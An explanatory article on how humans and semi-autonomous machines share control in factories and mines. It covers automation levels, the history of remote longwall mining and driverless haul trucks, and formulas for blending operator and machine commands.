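# Semi-autonomous machines in manufacturing and mining, and how humans and machines share control

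## What a semi-autonomous machine is, and three ways to share control

A semi-autonomous machine carries out part of a task without moment-to-moment human commands and depends on a person for the rest. Factories and mines have used such machines since the middle of the twentieth century. A machine tool may cut a programmed shape on its own after a machinist clamps the metal in place, and a mining truck may drive itself along a mapped road while someone in a control room chooses its next destination. In this arrangement, called shared control, the person and the machine both determine what the equipment does. How they divide the work affects how accidents happen and who is responsible for them.

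The mining industry has a formal definition. *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), a safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), applies the term "semi-autonomous" only to a mobile machine that runs in autonomous mode for part of its operating cycle and needs an operator's active control for some of its tasks. ISO issued a second edition in 2019 and confirmed it as current in 2024. Factory equipment mostly stays in one place, but it can depend on people in the same way, so the wider meaning is more useful.

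Two people carrying a table share control of it. Each bears some of the weight, and each can change where the table goes. If one steps left, the other feels the pull and has to follow or resist. If a plain wagon replaces one of them, it takes some of the load but rolls only where the remaining person pushes it, so it assists without controlling anything. If the wagon also has sensors and motors that steer it away from door frames, the person and the wagon both influence the path, and both work toward some result, such as the table arriving in one piece. Engineers use "control" to mean roughly this kind of influence, which is strong enough to bring events toward a preferred state or keep them there.

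Another person could direct the carriers by walking ahead, opening the door and calling out "turn it sideways". The table may go exactly where this person wants, but they never touch it, so they can do nothing in the moment if a carrier stumbles. Researchers disagree about whether directing counts as sharing control, which causes much of the confusion over the term.

### Sharing, trading and supervising

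The basic vocabulary comes from undersea robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with teleoperation, in which a person directly controls an underwater machine from somewhere safer, through cameras and a control desk. Adding a computer that could do some of the work raised the question of how the human and computer should work together. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes the 1978 answer, which is that they share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

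"Sharing" has since become a label for nearly everything, so it helps to call the first arrangement simultaneous control. Human and machine act on the same movement or decision at the same time. Some cars have a motor that applies a light torque to the steering wheel, toward the middle of the lane, while the driver's hands are turning it too. The angle of the wheel comes from both of them. (Engineers have several formulas for blending the two inputs.)

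In traded control, the human and the machine take turns, so only one of them is in control at any moment. With cruise control, for example, the driver hands control of the speed to the car and later takes it back. The machine can also start the handover. De Winter and colleagues also count automatic emergency braking as traded control, because the car takes over the brakes when a crash is close, whether or not the driver has pressed anything. A vehicle may also switch between human and machine control at a certain point on the map.

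Taking turns only works if people know whose turn it is, so they need to know the machine's mode, the state (manual, remote, autonomous or suspended) that determines who commands it and how it will react. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) explains that the mode governs the machine's response both to the user's input and to changes in the surroundings. For example, the same push on a lever might move a machine in one mode and do nothing in another. To show people nearby which mode a machine is in, ISO recommends a flashing green light for manual and a flashing blue one for autonomous.

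In supervisory control, the last of the three forms, a human sets goals, monitors and intervenes, while the machine closes the control loop itself. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces this form to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan about controlling a robot remotely.

Using an underwater arm to take a nut off a bolt illustrates "closing the loop". An operator could guide every turn of the arm's wrist with a joystick, or program a routine in which the arm grips the nut, turns it half a circle, pulls, and measures the resistance. The arm repeats the turn if the resistance is high, because the nut is still on its thread, and low resistance shows that the nut is free. The operator presses one button to start the routine, then watches the arm measure, compare and correct in a repeating cycle called the control loop. The operator stays outside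 this loop unless something goes wrong, and can then take back direct control by grabbing the joystick.

That last step is a trade of control, so supervisory and traded control overlap a good deal. De Winter and colleagues describe the human in traded control as someone who delegates tasks, supervises the automation and occasionally goes back to manual control. The two terms differ mainly in emphasis, since traded control refers to who has the controls at a given moment and supervisory control refers to what the person still does while the machine has them. A supervisor can also look after several machines, which is hard to do while controlling one manually.

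A single machine can mix these forms. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver whose steering wheel applies guiding torques but who works the pedals without help, so steering is simultaneous and speed is manual. If the driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, speed becomes traded. If the car instead has a gas pedal that pushes back against the foot, both steering and speed are simultaneous. It therefore makes more sense to classify each control input separately than to classify the car as a whole.

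### A narrow and a broad meaning of "shared control"

By the 2010s, "shared control" was a popular term without a settled meaning. Abbink and colleagues searched a large engineering library for it and found 348 publications from 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 from 2000 to 2016. Many authors never defined the term, and those who did disagreed. Sheridan once used it for a person who supervises some variables while directly controlling others, which is different from two parties working on the same thing at once.

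To clear this up, Abbink and colleagues proposed a strict definition, under which a human and a robot share control when they interact at the same time, within one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a changing task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. By "robot" they mean any machine that has some independence and acts physically on its surroundings, so a car with driver assistance can qualify.

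This definition excludes full automation, because no human takes part, and manual control, because no automation does. It also excludes traded control, because the human leaves the cycle and comes back later. A collision alarm doesn't count either, because it helps the driver perceive the danger but leaves all of the acting to the driver. The condition that either party could do the task alone also excludes the stabilising computers in certain military aircraft. These aircraft can't fly if the computer fails, so the pilot and computer are working at the same time on two different tasks. The boundary is not entirely clear, however, because Abbink and colleagues include exoskeletons, which support people beyond their physical limits, and it is not obvious how someone could do that work alone.

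Many researchers don't keep to the strict meaning. De Winter and colleagues complain that even human-factors specialists use the term for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human has a vital role, though many of these arrangements are trading. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) also uses the term loosely, for systems in which human and automation both contribute and the balance of authority shifts between them. One of its examples is a driver-support system that alerts an inattentive driver and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Neither step meets the strict definition, since the first is a warning and the second is a trade.

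The strict definition is probably better for designing a steering wheel, but it leaves out too much for factories and mines. When a control-room operator sends a truck down a road and the truck fails to stop for an obstacle, the collision depends on both of them, even if the operator gave the command ten minutes earlier. The same questions about safety and blame arise as when a human and a machine steer together. "Shared control" here therefore means any arrangement in which a human and a machine both determine what the equipment does, and "simultaneous control" means the strict kind.

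### How much of the task the machine does

Designers call the choice of who does what "function allocation". Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists some traditional ways to make that choice: give each function to the human or the machine, whichever is more capable; automate everything possible; or find the most economical split. Any of these can leave the machine doing a little or nearly everything, and Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale describes how much.

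At level 1 the human makes all the decisions, and the computer at most carries them out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. At level 10 the computer's program determines whether to do the job and whether to tell the human.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the human does nothing. If the operator is away, the machine does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

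The scale mostly describes choosing an action and carrying it out, with little about who gathered the information behind the choice. Sheridan later helped to fill that gap in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which div ​ides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high.

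A station that inspects metal castings might photograph each one with no human help. Software then measures the surface marks and highlights anything that looks like a crack. An inspector looks at the highlighted castings and decides which to scrap, and a mechanical arm drops those into a bin. Acquiring information and acting are almost fully automatic at this station, analysis is somewhat less so, and decision-making is hardly automatic at all.

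The main criticism of single-number scales is that a single number doesn't show which parts of the task the machine performs, and two machines with the same number can require quite different things of their operators. Level 5 might seem a fair compromise for the previous example, but it also fits a plant that has very little in common with it, where workers walk around reading gauges, type in the values, and then approve the valve setting that a computer has selected.

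Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters which stage is automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* tested thirty people on simulated work at various levels of automation, with occasional automation failures. Automating the action stage improved performance most while everything was working, but people removed from that stage recovered less well when the automation failed. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and improved situation awareness (knowing the present state of the machine and its surroundings well enough to predict what comes next), but improved performance only slightly. Oddly, human and computer did worse when they generated the options together than when either did so alone. Describing the automation with a single number would have hidden these differences, though a simulation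 with thirty people can't show how large they would be in a mine.

Automating one part of a job can also change how people perform the parts that stay manual. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight simulation in which twelve professional pilots had tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks. The computer helped only with targeting. In one condition it located and identified targets while the pilot kept the final say over releasing the weapon, and in another it did everything, including the release. Although tracking was always manual, the pilots made more tracking errors when they also had to do the targeting by hand.

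Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, has another objection to the ten levels, which is that they form a single line on which more automation always means less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a lot of both. Antilock brakes seem to fit his point because they regulate the braking by themselves while the driver remains in charge of the vehicle.

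The four stages also have critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to the researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and can make predictions that don't match real-life observations. The stages describe a machine reasonably well, but they aren't enough to predict what its operator will do.

### Operational, tactical and strategic layers

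A task also has layers, which differ in how quickly someone has to act. The operational layer is the moment-to-moment work, such as keeping the table level and off the door frame. The tactical layer is the next manoeuvre, such as turning the table sideways or letting the person at the front go through first. The strategic layer is where the table is going and why. Each layer involves all four stages, since a person choosing a route gathers information, analyses it, decides and acts as a person steering does, but more slowly.

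On this view, the person calling out directions influences the tactical layer but not the operational one, so whether they "share control" depends on which layers one counts.

The word "autonomous" has the same problem. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline from the NSW Resources Regulator in Australia, repeats the definition from ISO's 2019 edition, in which a machine in autonomous mode performs all its safety-critical and mining functions, within its defined operations, without operator interaction. But a note to the definition allows the operator to provide the destination. A truck can therefore be in autonomous mode, steering and braking by itself, while a person makes the strategic decisions. Different layers can also have different forms of control. For example, a control-room operator might choose every destination, occasionally overrule the truck on which vehicle goes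 first at a junction, and leave all the steering to the truck.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Knowing who controlled what is not enough to determine who was responsible, partly because people use "responsibility" to mean several things. Role responsibility means the duties that come with a person's post. Causal responsibility is how much a person's actions influenced the outcome. Moral responsibility is whether the person deserves blame or praise for the outcome, and philosophers have competing theories about when someone does. Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm through a penalty or compensation.

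ISO's 2017 definitions are mostly about roles. The operator controls, and is responsible for, the operation of the machine and its supporting system. The site manager has overall responsibility for the operators and the site, and the system integrator is responsible for design, installation and setup. The standard has a separate category for features such as traction control and antilock brakes, which automate one function of a machine that a person is driving. Such a feature can take limited authority without a command, but the operator remains "solely responsible for safe operation".

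Suppose the traction control on a loader malfunctions on a wet ramp and the loader slides into a parked pickup with someone inside. The operator clearly had role responsibility, because safe operation was entirely the operator's job. But the operator may have had very little influence on the slide, and few people would blame someone who drove carefully and braked in time. Legal responsibility might fall on someone else entirely. The NSW Resources Regulator points out that in New South Wales, the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 places the primary duty of care on the business, which must ensure the safety of its workers and others at work as far as is reasonably practicable.

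## From remote-controlled coal faces and programmed machine tools to driverless fleets

Factories and mines both automated work gradually, but they tended to take different first steps. Factories usually began by automating a movement, such as a cut or a lift, and kept people nearby to load the machine and check the result. Mines often began by moving operators away from falling roofs, dust and gas, while leaving them in control of nearly everything.

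### Copying a person's movements

In the late 1940s, Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago built one of the first of these machines, a pair of linked mechanical arms that let nuclear laboratory workers handle radioactive material without standing next to it. A person moved one arm on the safe side of a thick wall, and the other arm made the same movements on the far side. Engineers called this a master-slave manipulator. It automated nothing, so the person still made every decision and controlled every movement.

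A machinist at a milling machine turns handles to move the metal past a spinning cutter. After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to have motors do the turning. In record-playback, the machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the movements on magnetic tape, then played them back to make the next part. General Electric built such a system in 1946 and 1947. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the cutter's path from a drawing and punched it into a tape as a list of numbers. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, developed this idea with money from the US Air Force, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

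With either method, the machine did the cutting while a person loaded the metal and watched. Record-playback needed a skilled machinist to make the instructions on the shop floor, whereas numerical control let office staff write them.

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble gave the best-known explanation for why numerical control won out over record-playback. He argued that record-playback was workable, but companies dropped it partly because it left machinists in charge. American managers had just been through a wave of strikes and wanted to control the pace and method of work. The Air Force was willing to pay for an expensive system that ordinary workshops would not have bought. On this account, numerical control's technical merits don't fully explain its success, because it also suited the people paying for it.

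One objection to Noble's argument is that record-playback couldn't do the same work as numerical control. Aircraft makers wanted curved surfaces defined by calculations, and a machinist can't record a movement that no one can make accurately by hand. A recording also copies the machinist's mistakes, and a design change may require a new recording. Another objection is that numerical control didn't determine who would write the programs. Sorge and colleagues compared British and West German factories in *Microelectronics and Manpower in Manufacturing* (1983) and found that German firms more often had machinists write the programs for later, computer-controlled tools. Noble is probably right that record-playback got less of a chance than it deserved, but he is less convincing on whether it could have replaced numerical control in aircraft work.

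The idea survived in robots. In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal castings out of a die-casting machine. Someone led the arm through the positions it needed, and the robot stored and repeated them. The robot took over the dangerous lifting, while people still taught it, repaired it and made any decision that depended on noticing something unusual.

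Twenty years later this was still normal. In *Human Factors and Robotics*, Parsons and Kearsley (1981) described "teach and playback" as one of the main ways to program a robot. An operator either steered the arm with a control box or physically pulled it through the task. Some machine-tool tapes, they noted, were made in much the same way. They estimated that the world had about 10,000 industrial robots, which sensed very little. Most relied on simple switches and light beams, which could, for example, keep a metal press from closing until the robot had withdrawn its hand. Parsons and Kearsley thought factories were unlikely to exclude people entirely, and that the main design problem was how to divide the labour between people and robots.

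Robots like these usually worked behind fences, which separated the human and machine parts of the job. Collaborative robots, or "cobots", let workers and machines handle the same task together. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin at Northwestern University developed the first ones in the mid-1990s, after General Motors looked for better ways to help workers lift and position heavy car parts. The original cobots supplied little or no force of their own. A worker pushed the load, and the cobot turned its wheels to keep the load on a safe path.

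"Cobot" now mostly means a light, motorised arm that limits its force and speed so that it can work near people. The Danish company Universal Robots sold its first in 2008. Many of these arms work beside a person but on a separate task, sharing only the floor space. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports that factories had roughly 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024 and that cobots made up about a tenth of the new ones installed in 2023.

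### The remotely operated coal face

Britain's coal industry tried to hand over much more of the job to machines at once. In longwall mining, a cutting machine called a shearer runs back and forth along a wall of coal about 200 metres long, and a row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof and steps forward after each pass. Miners at first worked each support's valves by hand. 911Metallurgist's *Remote Control of Longwall Operations* describes how this changed in stages. First, one miner could start a bank of about ten supports from a single place, and each support moved once the one before it had finished. Electric controls then let someone do the same from too far away to see the supports.

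The National Coal Board, which ran the nationalised mines, called this last arrangement the Remotely Operated Longwall Face (ROLF). Its chairman, Lord Robens, decided in late 1961 to equip two whole faces, and they started up in early 1963 at Newstead and Ormonde collieries in the East Midlands. *Compte rendu de la conférence sur le contrôle à distance* (Chandelle, De Greef and Liegeois, 1965) reports on an engineering conference about the project. The operator sat at a desk in a tunnel at the end of the face. At Newstead, once the shearer had gone about 30 metres on its return run, the operator pressed a start button and the supports moved up in sequence without further commands.

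The shearer also adjusted its own cutting height. It carried a radioactive source that sent gamma rays into the floor and a detector that measured how many came back. This reading indicated how much coal lay between the machine and the rock below, and a hydraulic mechanism used it to raise or lower the cut. This was a form of supervisory control, and it came four years before Ferrell and Sheridan's article on the subject.

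People still dug the roadways and the recesses at each end of the face by conventional methods, and they found and repaired faults. Anyone walking beside the shearer could take control of it, and manual commands overrode the automatic ones. The machinery could have moved several groups of supports at once, but for safety the designers let only one support at a time release the roof, as miners did by hand.

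A desk operator needed only about two weeks of training, according to Chandelle and colleagues, but repairs required an electronics specialist and the equipment was expensive. At Newstead, the circuit that selected the next support often failed once or twice each time the row moved up, which the engineers considered unacceptable. At Ormonde, faults eventually fell to one or two a week. The gamma-ray detector could measure no more than 7.5 centimetres of coal, and grooves in the floor, loose coal or a band of stone could cause false readings. A support could also extend into a hole in the roof and carry no weight without the desk operator knowing, though a miner standing there would have been much more likely to notice.

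The government was hopeful at first. Hansard (1963), the official record of Britain's Parliament, records the minister John Peyton calling the two faces "a major advance in safety" because they exposed fewer men to danger. In July 1964 he reported trials of two types of equipment at four collieries in the East Midlands and Durham, but warned that such methods were "not universally applicable" (Hansard, 1964). A year later the ministry still called the results encouraging (Hansard, 1965).

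The Board had hoped to start ten more installations during 1965 and to run one entire colliery by remote control. In October 1966 it had two faces "making partial use of these techniques" (Hansard, 1966), with average outputs of 2,200 and 4,500 tons a week.

Labour relations caused some of the trouble. The Board had spent £18 million modernising Bevercotes, a Nottinghamshire colliery, for automation, and an MP complained that a wage dispute had then left it idle for a year (Hansard, 1966). A minister told the House of Lords that the Board had since announced it would run the pit under the existing national wage agreements and accept a five-day week to avoid further delay (Hansard, 1966). But a dispute at one pit can't explain why remote operation spread so little elsewhere.

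The technical explanation is stronger. *Unfolding longwall automation* (Rowland, 2025) quotes Fiona Mavroudis of the German equipment maker Eickhoff, who says that the technology of the time and the harsh conditions underground ruled out a fully reliable system. ROLF had automated the regular part of the work and left the irregular part to people, and coal seams are irregular in many ways. But in 1976 automating coal extraction was still the main goal of the Board's mining research, according to Hansard (1976).

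The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering's *Technology in Australia 1788-1988* (1988) concluded that ROLF had been important but "did not succeed in achieving 'manless' extraction". It also judged, far too optimistically it now seems, that by 1987 automation could work along virtually the whole face, with only the turn at each end and likely industrial disputes as barriers.

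### Moving the operator before automating the machine

American mines relied more on the continuous miner, a machine that cuts into the coal with a toothed, rotating drum. Its operator traditionally rode on board, close to unsupported roof. Radio control let the operator stand further back while making the same decisions as before. *Radio remote control continuous miner operator positioning* (1992), a US Bureau of Mines study, noted that this also spared the operator the machine's shocks and vibration and could improve the view, if the operator stood in the right place.

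A similar change took place on American longwalls, though it was modest compared with ROLF. In 1984 NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, published *How to Reduce Shearer Operators' Dust Exposure By Using Remote Control*, which describes controls that let one of the shearer's operators stand up to 20 feet away, in cleaner air. The machine had to do much less than under ROLF because someone could still see the coal.

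Operating a machine from farther away required more equipment. *Controlling a Thin-Seam Miner 500 Feet from the Face* (Kwitowski, Schiffbauer and Mayercheck, 1986) describes a continuous miner with video cameras and a separate operator station at least 500 feet back. Schnakenberg's *Progress Toward a Reduced Exposure Mining System* describes a larger programme, which the Bureau began in 1986, to relocate the operators of several kinds of machine. The Bureau planned to use "computer-assisted" teleoperation, which would keep a person in command but have the machine supply some of the information and control that the person lost by moving away. Schnakenberg's requirements included sensors on the machine's moving parts, a navigation system, and a way to detect the boundary between coal and rock.

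This research continued through the 1990s. *Coal Mining* (1996) reported successful teleoperated systems for highwalls, which are coal seams that surface mining has exposed. People stay outside while the machine works in the hole. In ordinary underground workings, the crew still had to go in to support the roof behind the machine.

Because remote control meant the operator no longer had to sit on the machine, mines could also cut more than 20 feet beyond the last supported roof before stopping. If the machine lost power there, somebody had to reset it. The U.S. Bureau of Mines' *Remote Reset Systems for Continuous Mining Machines Used in Extended Cuts* (1994) warned that workers were tempted to break the rules and dart under the unsupported roof to do so. Remote control had moved the operator out of danger for cutting but not for resetting, so the Bureau's solution was to make the reset remote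 as well.

Longwalls, meanwhile, achieved some of what ROLF had attempted, but piecemeal. Eickhoff introduced automatic speed control for shearers in the late 1960s, and one of its machines made the first "memory cut" in a German mine in the 1980s, according to International Coal News. As in record-playback, an operator steers the shearer through a pass, and the machine repeats the recorded heights until the seam changes and someone has to correct them.

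Keeping the face straight took longer to automate. According to the consultancy ACIL Allen (2019), miners used to stop the machine periodically and adjust its position by hand, close to the coal and the machinery. Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, began an intensive project on longwall automation in 1999 with coal industry support. In October 2008, the manufacturer Joy signed an agreement to sell the resulting system. Moranbah North was the first mine to receive it, according to International Coal News. Modern shearers use inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring the machine's motion and so works without satellites.

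Mines adopted these features unevenly. *The new world* (Tomlinson, 2007) reported a survey covering 70% of American longwall faces, in which the average face was about half as automated as the most automated one. The most advanced longwalls now have operators in control rooms on the surface. Even so, Mavroudis told Rowland that longwall mining "remains a human-in-the-loop process". Her company sells this equipment, so she has little reason to understate what it can do.

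### Driverless trucks and trains

The biggest success came above ground with haul trucks, which are easier to automate. A haul truck follows roads that the mine has built and surveyed, under an open sky where satellite positioning works. It makes the same trip many times a day, and except during loading, it mainly has to avoid touching anything. Caterpillar ran two driverless trucks at a Texas limestone quarry in the mid-1990s, but no one sold such a system for regular production until more than a decade later.

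Komatsu did so in 2008 with FrontRunner, a system it installed at the Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile. The truck controlled its own steering, speed and braking, and tipped out its load. People still loaded it, maintained it and repaired its roads, and control-room operators handled problems the control system couldn't resolve. In the terms used earlier, the machine took over the operational layer and part of the tactical one.

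Railways followed in July 2018, when the mining company Rio Tinto ran its first driverless delivery of iron ore in Western Australia. The train carried about 28,000 tonnes over 280 kilometres to the port of Cape Lambert. The railway was the first autonomous one for "heavy haul", meaning very long and heavy freight trains. Trains don't steer, and signals already controlled where they could go, so the main tasks left to automate were driving to the speed limits and stopping when necessary. Staff in Perth supervised the trains from more than 1,000 kilometres away.

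### Counting the machines in use

Xinhua's *From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment* (2026) reports an independent count by the analytics company GlobalData, which found 2,080 driverless mining trucks in operation worldwide in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later. China had 2,108 of the 2025 total, or 55%.

Manufacturers' figures are newer and larger, but they count different things. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th "ultra-class" autonomous truck in April 2026, at a gold mine in Nevada, according to Canadian Mining Journal. That total goes back to 2008, so it may include trucks that have been retired. Komatsu also reports that FrontRunner customers have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes of material.

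*Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese company CiDi had a fleet of more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. Three weeks later, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) put the company's total shipments at more than 1,900. CiDi is unlikely to have put 200 trucks to work in three weeks, so the gap probably comes mostly from the difference between shipping a truck and operating it. The Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Çin madenlere robot ordusu indiriyor* notes that an earlier CiDi figure of 1,500 included trucks still on their way to customers.

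Another Chinese supplier, EACON, announced in October that it had installed its system on over 1,500 battery-electric trucks, according to *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (Edstrom, 2026). Together the two companies claim about 3,400 vehicles, far more than GlobalData's figure for the whole of China in mid-2025. Much of the difference could be real growth, because the worldwide count rose by 84% in the year to mid-2025, but only a newer independent count would show how much. Even in China, only about 10% of mining trucks are driverless, according to Dünya.

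The number of trucks is also a poor guide to how much work they do. The Komatsu truck in Nevada carries 290 tonnes, while CiDi's models carry 60 to 100, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Phát hiện 1.700 xe tải không người lái*. The Komatsu hauls as much per trip as about three to five CiDi trucks.

Two tonnages reported for Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, are easy to confuse. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports a claim by the mine's owner, Hancock Iron Ore, and the equipment supplier Epiroc that 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material there. *Roy Hill enters second decade of running Pilbara ore mine from Perth* (Shahid, 2026) also gives a figure above 500 million tonnes, but for ore shipped since 2015. The figures match by coincidence, since driverless trucks carry waste rock as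 well as ore, and the mine was shipping ore long before it had converted all 78 trucks.

Epiroc calls Roy Hill the world's largest "fully autonomous mine" that isn't tied to one truck manufacturer. "Fully autonomous" refers to the haulage, and people still dig up the rock and load it into the trucks.

### Jobs that stayed with people

Digging is much harder to automate than driving because a shovel has to push into rock, while a truck only has to avoid it. Blasted rock comes in all sizes, and the machine's sensors can't detect how the pieces are wedged together under the surface. A skilled operator feels the bucket stall and changes its angle or tries another spot. In the late 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an excavator that could load trucks by itself about as fast as an expert, but it worked in soft material. Suppliers are still cautious about automating digging.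 CiDi, which sells driverless trucks by the hundred, offers excavators that are only semi-autonomous, according to Soha.

A dragline is a very large excavator that drags a bucket toward itself on ropes, then swings it round and empties it. The bucket adds another difficulty for automation because it hangs freely and keeps swaying after the boom stops, so the control system has to anticipate the sway. CSIRO spent years on this problem and automated the swing, which is fairly regular, while the operator continued to fill the bucket.

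In underground coal mining, automation has lagged in roadway development, the work of driving the tunnels that a longwall needs before it can start. ROLF left this work to conventional methods in 1963, and it still depends heavily on crews. Cutting the coal is only one part of it. The review *Remote Control For Continuous Miners* (Gent, 1975) also covers roof control, haulage, ventilation, power supply and rock dusting, the spreading of powdered stone so that coal dust can't explode. Machines and people share these jobs in one narrow tunnel, and each job can hold up the others. If only the cutting machine is automated, it may just end up waiting for the people bolting the roof.

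Electronics are harder to use in these tunnels too. Any device in an explosive atmosphere must not be able to ignite gas. Karol Bartodziej of the Polish manufacturer FAMUR told Rowland that electronics makers often stop selling a product before a version that meets this requirement can be developed. Coal mines are also a small market, so few companies try to develop such devices.

Size and regularity also affect automation above ground. Epiroc says quarries lagged behind big surface mines in automation because quarry layouts vary more and conditions there are more complex. Heidelberg Materials, one of the largest producers of building materials, expected to have only about 30 autonomous vehicles worldwide by the end of 2026.

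In 1963 the gamma-ray detector was meant to find the boundary between coal and rock on the longwall, but Mavroudis told Rowland that no system yet does this reliably as the geology changes, and that maps of the seam are not precise enough to steer by without human correction. Machines are also not good at recognising blockages and dangerous conditions, so operators often still walk alongside the shearer to look for them.

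## Human and machine moving the same tool at the same time

In aircraft factories, as in coal mines, the work isn't always exactly where the drawings put it. A drilling machine can follow a drawing very accurately, but if a panel is a centimetre out of place, the hole will be too. A person would notice the mistake but would drill more slowly and less steadily. In simultaneous control, the person and the machine move the drill together, which is meant to combine the person's ability to notice mistakes with the machine's speed and steadiness.

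Owan, Garbini and Devasia tested simultaneous control of a tool by a human and a machine in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015), with funding from Boeing. Their robot arm had to put a peg, which stood in for a drill bit, into a hole.

### One pass through the loop

The control system first senses the human's command. In the peg experiment, the operator moved a handle on a desk, and the handle's position was the command.

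The control system then has to estimate what the operator is trying to do. This was easy with the peg because there was only one hole to aim for. When there are six parts on a workbench, the system has to work out which one the operator is reaching for. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods. One keeps a probability for each possible target and updates it as the hand moves, so a movement to the left makes the parts on the left more likely. Another trains a neural network on recordings of earlier movements, which can be very accurate but tends to go wrong when the operator does something that isn't in the recordings.

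Next, the machine computes its own command. The peg robot followed a preplanned path to the hole's position in the drawing. The control system then turns the two commands into one, a step engineers call arbitration. Finally, the operator gets feedback. For the peg robot, a camera showed the real hole once the peg was close, and motors in the handle pushed gently toward the machine's path. The operator responds to what they see and feel, and the loop begins again. The main software ran at about 20 cycles a second, and the forces in the handle changed much faster.

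Arbitration can combine the two commands or select one. Cimolino and Graham classified 55 systems this way in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2022), and 42 of them combine the commands. Their examples range from video games to surgery, but the six fields they covered do not include manufacturing or mining.

### Blending the two commands

The simplest way to combine two commands is to average them:

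u = a · u_machine + (1 − a) · u_human

Here u is the command the motors receive, such as a speed or a position, and a is a weight that ranges from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full machine control).

Designers set the weight in several ways. The easiest is to keep it constant. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) used 0.5, chosen by rule of thumb. Operators can get used to a constant weight, but it gives the machine as much influence when the machine is badly wrong as when it is right.

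A common alternative is to raise the machine's weight as it becomes more confident about the person's intention. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) does this but caps the weight at 0.8 so that the person always keeps some control, although at that weight a full push on the joystick counts for only a fifth of the result.

A robot can also infer what someone wants with high confidence and still be bad at doing it. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) therefore multiplies a confidence score for the intention by one for the robot's ability, and gives the robot's command less weight when it points in a different direction from the person's. For example, if the confidence scores alone would give an even split, the robot's weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.27 when the person pushes in exactly the opposite direction. *BlenDAgger*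 (2026) has a similar rule that also gives the person more control when they push hard, and it changes the weight gradually so that they have time to react.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), the user chooses how much weight to give human and machine input, and can change it during the task. Only the direction of movement is blended. The joystick sets the speed, so the arm stops when the user lets go, unless it is already very close to its target.

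The machine's weight can also depend on the risk of failure, as in Owan and colleagues' work, where it equals 1 minus the probability that the machine will fail. Their robot treated the hole's height as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The formula therefore gives the machine a weight of 0.84 when the peg is 10 millimetres above the expected surface and 0.5 when the peg reaches it. Rules based on confidence in the person's intention usually give the machine more weight as the tool approaches the target, because its estimate of the target becomes more certain. For drilling, giving the person more control near the surface makes more sense, because an error in the drawing matters most there.

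Under this rule, the weight fluctuated rapidly when the operator and machine disagreed strongly near the hole. Owan and colleagues fixed this with a filter that slowed the changes to roughly the speed of a human reflex.

Their suggested extension of the rule to several kinds of failure looks wrong. It multiplies the failure probabilities together and subtracts the result from 1. With two independent failures, each 50% likely, the machine gets a weight of 0.75, although its chance of avoiding both is only 25%. The peg experiment involved only one kind of failure, so this doesn't affect its results.

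In that experiment, a practised operator did 70 runs with shared control and the robot did another 70 alone, with the hole up to 30 millimetres to one side of its expected position. The robot alone failed more often than it succeeded once the error passed 6 millimetres. With the operator's help it succeeded every time, but took 5.79 seconds on average instead of 4.52. A person can clearly correct a robot that has no way of detecting its own error. The experiment included no manual runs, so it doesn't show whether sharing control was better than letting the operator do the whole job.

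### When the average is worse than either command

Suppose a remotely operated loader blends commands by giving the control system's a weight of 0.7 and the operator's a weight of 0.3. The operator commands 1.0 metre per second, but the control system commands 0 because its sensors have detected something ahead. The loader moves at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3 metres per second, a speed that neither commanded. If the obstacle is real, the loader creeps into it. If the sensors have detected only a cloud of dust, the operator needlessly loses most of the loader's speed and can't regain it by pushing the lever harder, since reaching 1.0 metre per second would take a command of 3.3. A safety stop should therefore override the operator's command instead of being averaged with it.

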